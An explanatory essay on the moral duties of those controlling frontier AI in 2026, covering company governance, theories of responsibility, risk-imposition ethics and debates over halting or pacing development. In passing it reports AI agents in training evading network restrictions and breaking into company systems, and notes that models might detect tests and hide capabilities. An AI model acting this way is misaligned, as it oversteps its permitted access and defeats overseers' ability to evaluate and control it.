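# Moral obligations of those who hold decisive power over frontier AI

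## Who makes the decisions about frontier AI, and why power brings duties

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work, and the governments of the United States and China have most of the legal power over those companies. A power holder is a person or government that can start, stop, speed up, slow down or redirect the work. Perhaps a dozen of these people have a great deal of influence, and their decisions affect billions of others who had no part in selecting them.

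Moral philosophers have long asked what people with power owe to everyone else. The question became pressing for frontier AI partly because of what the power holders themselves said. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

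### The decisions at issue

The most basic decision is whether to train a stronger model. A company largely makes this decision years in advance, when it orders the computers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A chief executive who wanted to skip the next model would still have to pay for the machines meant to train it.

The next decision is when to release a model and to whom. A company may use a model internally before releasing it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI credited an internal version of its Astra model with advances on ten open mathematical problems while the public still had no access to it. By the time a chief executive approves a release, other people have already made many choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions,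 including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

Companies also choose their customers. The contested customers are the armed forces, and a company can sell to them freely, sell on conditions, or refuse. Companies choose their models' values too, usually by writing a document that describes how a model should behave and training the model to follow it. Anthropic's document includes a rule that its models must never resist being shut down.

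Governments decide what to permit and which chips and models can cross their borders. A company can preempt those decisions by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy and alter the model and nobody can recall it. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance with openly available weights.

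### Who holds these decisions in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most elaborate control structure of the five leading American developers. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Companies must disclose who controls them before listing, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two unusual shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold the other through their own company, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%.

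Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, it counts in proportion to the public's votes. Their share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. In October 2026, four trustees were in place and a fifth seat was empty. The four were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

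Formally, the trust has final control over who runs Anthropic, because the board can dismiss the chief executive and the trust picks most of the board. How secure that control is seems less clear. Shortly before the listing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats, including four for the trust to fill, one of which was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. The trustees choose their own successors under an agreement the company has not published. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

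At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the board can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the operating company's directors and been able to remove them. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made that power one of their conditions for allowing the restructuring. The Foundation's oversight is weaker than it sounds, because the two boards had mostly the same members when the new structure began.

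Demis Hassabis has the least formal independence of the five because he runs Google DeepMind, a division of a much larger company. The chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent, can overrule or replace him. Alphabet's board has authority over both of them, and the company's two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have power over the board because their shares carry ten votes each and together give them about half of all votes.

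Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman of Meta and holds around 60% of its votes, again through ten-vote shares. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk is similarly protected from removal at xAI, which develops the Grok models and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his ten-vote shares let him elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the votes in that class, and his total holding lets him decide any shareholder vote.

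Governments can overrule all five, within limits. The US president directs the agencies that control exports of advanced chips and buy AI for the armed forces. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also require a company to put government orders ahead of its other work. The Trump administration has been wary of formal licensing, and the review process it was preparing in the summer of 2026 was to be voluntary. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the administration restricted or delayed frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Voters can replace a president, Congress can legislate or impeach, and courts can strike down agency actions. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had retaliated unlawfully against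 Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

In China, the most powerful decision-maker is the general secretary of the Communist Party, a post Xi Jinping has held since 2012. The party's Central Committee elects the general secretary and could in principle choose someone else. The post has no term limit, and no court or legislature acts independently of the party. Rules in force since 2023 require developers to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion, and regulators can order them to suspend the service. The head of a Chinese AI company therefore has much less freedom to resist the state than Altman or Amodei.

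None of these people controls the whole field. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that different groups hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it, but they cannot halt anything. A government's orders apply only within its borders. Each company can slow only itself, so much of the argument about duty concerns what one power holder can achieve alone.

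### Owned and borrowed power

These people differ in how securely they hold power, a morally important difference that their job titles don't show. Samo Burja, a writer on institutions, distinguishes owned power, which is hard for anyone to take back, from borrowed power, which lasts only while the lender is content. Musk and Zuckerberg hold power that is mostly owned. Altman and Hassabis hold borrowed power, because a board or a superior gave them their positions and can remove them. Amodei is somewhere in between. He has one of seven voices in a controlling vote that does not depend on wealth. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in that vote.

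Formal rules do not always show whose support a leader's power depends on. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Within days nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and the board took him back. Altman's position turned out to depend mostly on the staff and Microsoft, because they could have left the directors with an empty company.

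Probably nobody at the frontier of AI holds power without depending on others. Musk needs engineers and capital, and SpaceX raised $75 billion from the public in June 2026. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock that carries almost no votes, but Anthropic has reason to listen to them because it depends on large partners for money and computing. Investors like these have invested for growth. A leader who gave up growth for safety might find it harder to raise money again, and one whose power depends mostly on others might lose the job.

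Someone whose power was given by shareholders, voters or a party, and can be taken back by them, plausibly owes them something. But that person is still responsible for how they use the power while they have it. For example, a chief executive who could delay a release by three months before the board stepped in has any duty that comes with being able to cause that delay.

### Why power is thought to create duties

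The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the idea its best-known modern form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas argued that earlier ethics dealt with acts whose effects stayed among neighbours and within a lifetime, which was reasonable while human power was small. Because modern technology lets people alter the conditions of life for generations not yet born, he argued, their responsibility must extend as far as their power. Immanuel Kant had reasoned that if you ought to do something, you must be able to do it. Jonas instead reasoned from ability to duty, holding that if you can affect whether others live or die, you ought to take care of them.

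Jonas's model was a parent with a newborn child. The child has promised nothing and can give nothing back, but its helplessness in the parent's hands is enough to create the duty. Jonas saw the statesman's position as similar and drew from it a rule of caution that when humanity's survival is at stake, bad forecasts should count for more than good ones.

Critics have objected that Jonas tried to derive what people ought to do from facts about what exists. They have also been troubled by his suggestion that an authoritarian government might be better placed than a democracy to impose the sacrifices that caution demands. His model of responsibility is a parent's care for a newborn, which does not depend on the child's permission. Applied to AI companies, this model supports a duty of care but leaves open whether the people being cared for get any say.

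According to a narrower idea, the capacity principle, being best able to prevent a harm gives someone a duty to help prevent it. The political philosopher David Miller examined a version of it in "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), an article about who should put a bad situation right when many people could. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a philosophy blog post, quotes Miller's formulation, which assigns such responsibilities according to "the capacity of each agent to discharge them". Under this principle, for example, if a child is drowning off a crowded beach, the strongest swimmer should go in.

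The principle fits frontier AI rather well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safety tasks that only a frontier model's developer could take primary responsibility for. They include checking training data for security vulnerabilities, hardening the model against users who try to trick it into bypassing its safeguards, and giving it to the government for testing before release. Outsiders can press for this work, but they cannot do it without access to the system.

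Miller did not accept the principle as it stands. One objection is that capacity mixes up how effective an agent would be with how hard the effort would be for that agent. The best swimmer on the beach may be terrified of deep water. In the same way, the company whose pause would do the most good may be the one that a pause would ruin, and the principle does not settle whether it must pause anyway. Miller also complained that the principle ignores how people came to be able or unable to help, and who caused the trouble. Miller's own view was that an agent can be connected to a problem in several ways, such as having caused it, being to blame for it or being able to fix it, and that we have to weigh these connections case by case.

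The second objection makes AI developers' duties heavier. Unlike the swimmer on the beach, who is a bystander, a company that trains a model able to break into computers has helped to create the danger it is well placed to prevent. It would have some duty for that reason even if its capacity were modest. The capacity principle matters most for governments and investors that did not build the systems but could restrain those who did.

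The political theorist Iris Marion Young started from cases in which almost nobody is to blame in the ordinary sense. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) uses the clothing trade as its main example. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, bought from over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. The factory owners who mistreated their workers were under pressure from buyers, who were under pressure from their competitors. Young argued that a liability model, under which only the culprit is held responsible, misses most of what keeps such a system running. She proposed a social connection model instead, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust structure shares a responsibility to help change it.

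Not everyone shares this responsibility equally. Young proposed four parameters for deciding how much each agent should do: its power over the process, the privilege it gains from the process, its interest in changing the process, and its collective ability to act with others. Suppose a company has a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and is deciding whether to release it before outside testers have finished with it. The chief executive has a lot of power and privilege. A cloud company that supplies the computing may have no vote, but it would profit from the release and could make its support conditional. A single engineer has little power alone but does have collective ability. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking for tools to slow development. The manager of a hospital that attackers might target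 has hardly any power but the strongest interest in changing the process.

It seems harsh to hold the hospital manager responsible, since the manager is a likely victim. Young accepted this implication because she thought those who suffer from a structure know it best and have most reason to organise against it. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr, 2020) separates two steps in her account: taking part in the structure determines who is responsible, including whether the manager is, and the four parameters determine how much they should do. Gunnemyr argues that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. The AI case supports the claim that it is not necessary. A government that could block the model's release, but had never funded or used the model, takes no obvious part in the process, and it would be strange to excuse it for that reason.

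Young was writing about thousands of firms, none of which could direct the outcome, but a few people can direct a good part of what happens at the frontier of AI. It may be better to describe their responsibility simply as liability. Young's account is more useful for the engineers, investors and customers around them.

### Many hands, and duties that come with a role

Even when power is concentrated, it can be hard to identify afterwards who was responsible for a decision. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether ignorance or pressure excused them. Ignorance does not excuse someone who could have learned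 the facts with reasonable effort. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person often did not know and could not have known. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats the clerk and the minister alike and usually excuses both.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents undergoing internal training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July. No one directed the individual steps. The engineers had only some of the evidence, and the people with the authority to stop the tests may have had none.

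As a remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose attaching a named person to every consequential decision before anyone acts on it, and recording who objected and what became of the objection. This invites scapegoating, a worry they anticipate. They explain that the name is meant to keep a committee from obscuring who made the decision, and that the record should preserve everyone else's part too. The proposal would not settle who is to blame, but anyone asking Thompson's questions would at least know whom to start with.

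Power holders also have two kinds of duties, and most of the disagreements about them concern how the two relate. Role duties come with an office. Directors owe loyalty to their company, a president swears to uphold a constitution, and a trustee must follow the terms of the trust. General duties bind everyone, and include not killing, not deceiving, and not exposing strangers to serious danger without good reason. One school holds that a role mostly determines whose interests its holder should serve, and that society works better when people keep to their roles. The opposing school replies that no job contract can release people from what they owe to strangers.

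Some companies have tried to write the general duties into their directors' legal obligations. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only stockholders with a sufficiently large holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so members of the public cannot take directors to court for balancing these interests badly.

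### The two disputes

One dispute is about what the power holders owe everyone else. Some think they must stop building more capable systems. Others think they should keep building, but carefully and more slowly, as Amodei urged in September 2026. A third group thinks the deeper wrong is that so few people decide, and that the power holders must share their power and answer for its use. The papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* also demands this. A fourth group thinks a leader's duty is mainly to the owners, voters or nation that put the leader in office.

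The other dispute is about who should tell the power holders about their duties, and how. Religious leaders, scholars and citizens can teach general principles and leave the power holders to apply them. They can also publicly urge a named person, company or government to do its duty. Supporters of named appeals think that when so few people make the decisions, addressing only "developers" lets each of them assume the message is for someone else. Opponents say that such appeals take sides between rivals, that the speakers have no right to make them, or that they change nothing.

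## The view that they must stop

On the strictest view of what power holders owe everyone else, the people building more capable AI systems must stop, even if their rivals carry on. The argument is that the builders themselves grant that their work carries a serious chance of catastrophe, that the people who would die have not agreed to run the risk, and that nobody may expose others to such a risk for gains those others did not choose.

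Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, gives the fullest philosophical version of this view in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision in the summer of 2025 over whether to release GPT-5, and notes three differences. Nobody knew the probability of disaster, far more was at stake for good and ill, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three add to Altman's duty of restraint. The higher stakes seem to count both for and against release, though, because a very useful AI system could do much more good than saving a family five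 minutes.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show the decision was right, any more than a safe landing would vindicate the driver. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but their report still called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. The people who made that decision did not know, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

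### What the builders concede

Critics of the companies can build their case on warnings from several of the companies' own leaders. Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, recalls that in 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), though that phrase presumably covers more than extinction.

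On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% within the next decade. Hubinger, who stayed in his job, believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental work.

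Many readers suspected a sales pitch, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a frightening product can look like a valuable one. But Coxon had less to gain than most. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so a higher valuation would earn him nothing. His charge was also narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake.

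Critics can rely on a concession about the danger only when arguing with the person who made it. When reporters asked President Trump that month about slowing down, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. With him, critics would have to argue that the danger is real. Häggström briefly argues that machines could become far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control, perhaps soon, and that unless their makers succeed in giving them the right goals, they may pursue other goals at our expense.

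### Roulette, toast and traffic

Philosophers use the term risk imposition for exposing people to a chance of harm they have not agreed to bear. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The chamber is empty and the man never finds out. Most of us would still say the player wronged him, which suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk as well as not to be harmed.

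Without limits, that right would forbid nearly everything. Making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the person next door. Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, points out that anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die. If drivers needed every resident's consent, any one resident could stop all the others from driving. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concluded that the right seems untenable unless someone can say how much risk is too much.

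The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction we would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI could save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time, because if each new model carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be gone after 35 releases.

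Smith raises a different problem with a per-person limit on risk. If the roulette player picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, the chance of death is about 1 in 600,000, yet the player still may not pull the trigger for fun. Such a limit also gives people a reason to spread danger around. Dumping a toxic chemical in a pond might give the one neighbour who shares it a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, while dumping it in a river might give a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance each. Each person's risk is lower with the river, but the chance that somebody gets hurt rises from one in a thousand to nearly two in three.

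Smith proposes asking whether the harm would need a special explanation. If making the toast killed the neighbour, we would look for a fault, perhaps bad wiring or a gas leak. If the roulette player killed the sleeping man, we would need no such explanation, however many revolvers there were. Smith does not discuss AI, but his test seems to separate present models from superintelligence. GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from current models "low", and if one of them caused a mass disaster, investigators would look for what had failed. If a company built a superintelligent system with no plan for controlling it and then lost control, the loss would need little further explanation.

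Hansson looks instead at how people share risks and benefits. He gives everyone a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them get to travel. Frontier AI divides risks and benefits much less evenly. A farmer who never uses a chatbot would die in the same catastrophe as an OpenAI shareholder, but imposes no comparable risk in return and probably has a much smaller share of the gains. The builders can answer that better medicine would reach the farmer too. If so, the exchange might be fair if the risk were low enough, but somebody would have to show that it is.

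The rule that survives the driving objection is therefore that people may impose a risk without each person's consent if the risk is small, those exposed to it benefit from the practice, and disaster would take some unusual failure. The rule doesn't imply a single number for "small," but governments have had to choose numbers for dangerous industries, and their choices give a rough idea.

### Hubinger's estimate and the British limit

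In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set the highest risk it would normally tolerate for members of the public at a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year. It regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. Hubinger's figure was over 10% in ten years. If the chance were exactly 10%, and the same every year, it would be 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%, per year. This is roughly a hundred times the HSE's limit and ten thousand times its broadly acceptable level.

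The comparison is too lenient on the builders in one respect, because a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for everyone dying at once. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths a year, which no regulator would accept. The HSE treats a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 as intolerable for a single accident at an industrial site that kills 50 people or more. Hubinger's estimate is about 50 times that limit, for an event that would kill 160 million times as many people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for a far stricter limit in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasoned from the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown that the limit for extinction should be somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

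The comparison is shaky in other respects. The HSE calls its figures "merely guidelines" and warns that its limit for multiple deaths may not suit other kinds of hazard. Safety engineers can draw on accident records, whereas Hubinger gave a personal judgement and did not explain how extinction would happen. The danger is also unlikely to be the same every year. Hubinger was mainly worried about future systems that improve themselves, so we can't use a ten-year average to condemn a model released this year.

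Critics object that all such figures are guesses. Axios called the September warnings impossible to validate, and noted that inside a lab a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But the risk would fall to the HSE's limit only if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, with a true figure near one in a thousand for the decade. Being sure of that would take a lot of evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts that Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

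Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show before release that the risk is small. We expect the same of a firm that wants to open a chemical plant. But AI developers may be unable to do it. As Häggström points out, no set of tests covers everything a model will meet in use, and a capable model might notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. A demand for proof could therefore become a ban with no end date, and supporters of the demand ought to be open about that.

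Häggström also avoids basing the case for stopping on tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he is wary of multiplying minute chances by enormous losses, since the same method, taken far enough, would make it impractical to cross the street. The case therefore depends on the risk being substantial. Current estimates give good reason to think it is, but they are much too rough to distinguish a 3% risk from a 30% one, or to show how much a slower pace would reduce it.

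### Whether eight billion people could consent

Informed consent works in medicine because each patient can refuse treatment without stopping anyone else's, but nobody can opt out of extinction. Giving everyone a veto would let one person end frontier AI development, yet Hansson would deny that there was informed consent if nobody had a veto. A patient dying of cancer might also accept a gamble on AI-designed drugs that a healthy parent would refuse, and no arrangement could give both of them what they want.

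Häggström accepts this and asks for something weaker, the democratic consent of the population. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. The Statement on Superintelligence, the best-known public call to stop, includes a similar condition. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released it on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until the work has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and under control. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mix of signers: the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The institute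 later listed 134,015 signatures.

The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The poll should be read with some caution because the institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time. Americans also cannot consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, and no existing institution could put the question to the whole world.

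If unanimous consent is impossible, then unanimity is the wrong standard, but that doesn't entitle the builders to go ahead without any consent. Democracies approve nuclear power stations over some neighbours' objections, typically after public hearings and with a regulator who can refuse. No government has put superintelligence through a comparable process.

### Who would have to stop, and what

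Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, hold the most severe position. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. For someone who believes this, consent and fair shares hardly matter, because nobody would live to enjoy the gains. Their case depends on the forecast being right, whereas the argument from risk imposition would still apply to a leader who thought a good outcome was 90% likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from their claim and proposes a treaty. It acknowledges that the treaty would forgo useful AI, carry some risk of authoritarianism and give up the American lead.

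Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence disagree about how much it asks for. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, read it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. On either reading, companies could still build narrower tools for fields such as medicine or energy. The statement is harder to apply to a general model that improves a little every few months, because its makers may not know which version will be superintelligent.

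A treaty or a law would bind rivals as well, so someone can support either without thinking that a lone company must stop while the others go on. Russell also holds governments responsible, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. The stricter duty, to stop even alone, draws on the same comparison: a man may not pull the trigger merely because another man will if he doesn't. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei answered that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If he is right, roulette is a poor comparison, because a company that refused to build could leave everyone in more danger.

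Individuals can refuse without waiting for a treaty. The usual example is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler would get one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that its key claims were invented, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

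Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked himself why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work was used.

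Rotblat left after the rival had dropped out, so his example does not show that a builder must stop while rivals continue. Coxon's is closer to that case, because he quit the industry while rivals were still competing and urged other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. Neither man could have halted the project he left, whereas a chief executive might be able to. But Rotblat's example is awkward for any leader who justifies building by pointing to a rival. Such a leader should be able to say what would count as the rival dropping out, and should be ready to stop when it happens.

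## The view that they should build, but at a careful pace

Several people who run frontier AI companies think that refusing to build would also lead to deaths. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) opens with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later, and his own survival of an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also expects authoritarian governments to develop AI if careful companies hold back. On this view, a conscientious leader should build carefully and use the company's success to move the rest of the industry towards better practices.

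### The claim that delay kills

A stronger version of the argument counts against any slowdown. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

Suppose a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, about half of all the deaths in the world in a year. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so counting only lives, the delay is justified if it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points. For someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of 10%, a year of extra safety work would have to bring the risk down to about 9.6%. For someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, the delay could not be justified, because even removing the risk altogether would save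 only 8.2 million expected lives.

People dispute nearly every input. Thirty million looks very high for the next few years. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators. If trials and approvals are the bottleneck, delaying a model by a year need not delay every cure by a year. A better model would also do little for most people who die of malaria, which doctors can already treat. Defenders of the figure might answer that AI could eventually stop ageing, so nearly every death would count. But about 60 million people die each year, so even then the break-even cannot rise much above three-quarters of a percentage point.

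The other input is how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that. If only the careful companies waited, the risk might go up.

A lot also depends on whose lives we count. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he counted only people alive now. He compared building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, since all of us will otherwise die of something. He thought even a high risk was often worth taking, though he still saw a case for a short pause before full deployment. The surgery comparison is a serious answer to Häggström's taxi driver, but it leaves out the consent that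 surgeons get from a patient before operating.

The arithmetic also treats killing people as no worse than failing to save them. If killing is worse, a smaller cut in the risk is enough to justify waiting. Andreessen denies the difference by using the word "murder", but hardly anyone thinks a drug company murders the patients who die while it spends another year on safety trials.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

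In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described stopping or even substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable". By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he thought companies had to slow down. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was the summer's security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which he urged every frontier company to treat as if it had happened to them.

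He said he had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive or scheme in any interesting way, and studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On the figures above, a two-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, and would have to cut the risk by about 0.73 percentage points to make up for them. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, a great reduction would easily exceed that.

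The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company is following its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic promised this step unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require the other companies to do the same. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

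In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Constantin notes that the European Union has no equivalent to offer because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

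The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible. Amodei accepts that each side's compliance would be hard to verify. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes both safety talks with China and continued controls on American exports.

The first step does not require a company to slow down. It commits the company only to letting outside evaluators look, though they can report that it is moving too fast. The steps that would limit speed depend on rivals and governments. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought the outside evaluators were the most concrete part of an otherwise vague essay. The November essay is more specific and outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement,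 and govern the pace of frontier development more generally.

### What the rivals answered

The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis thought the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

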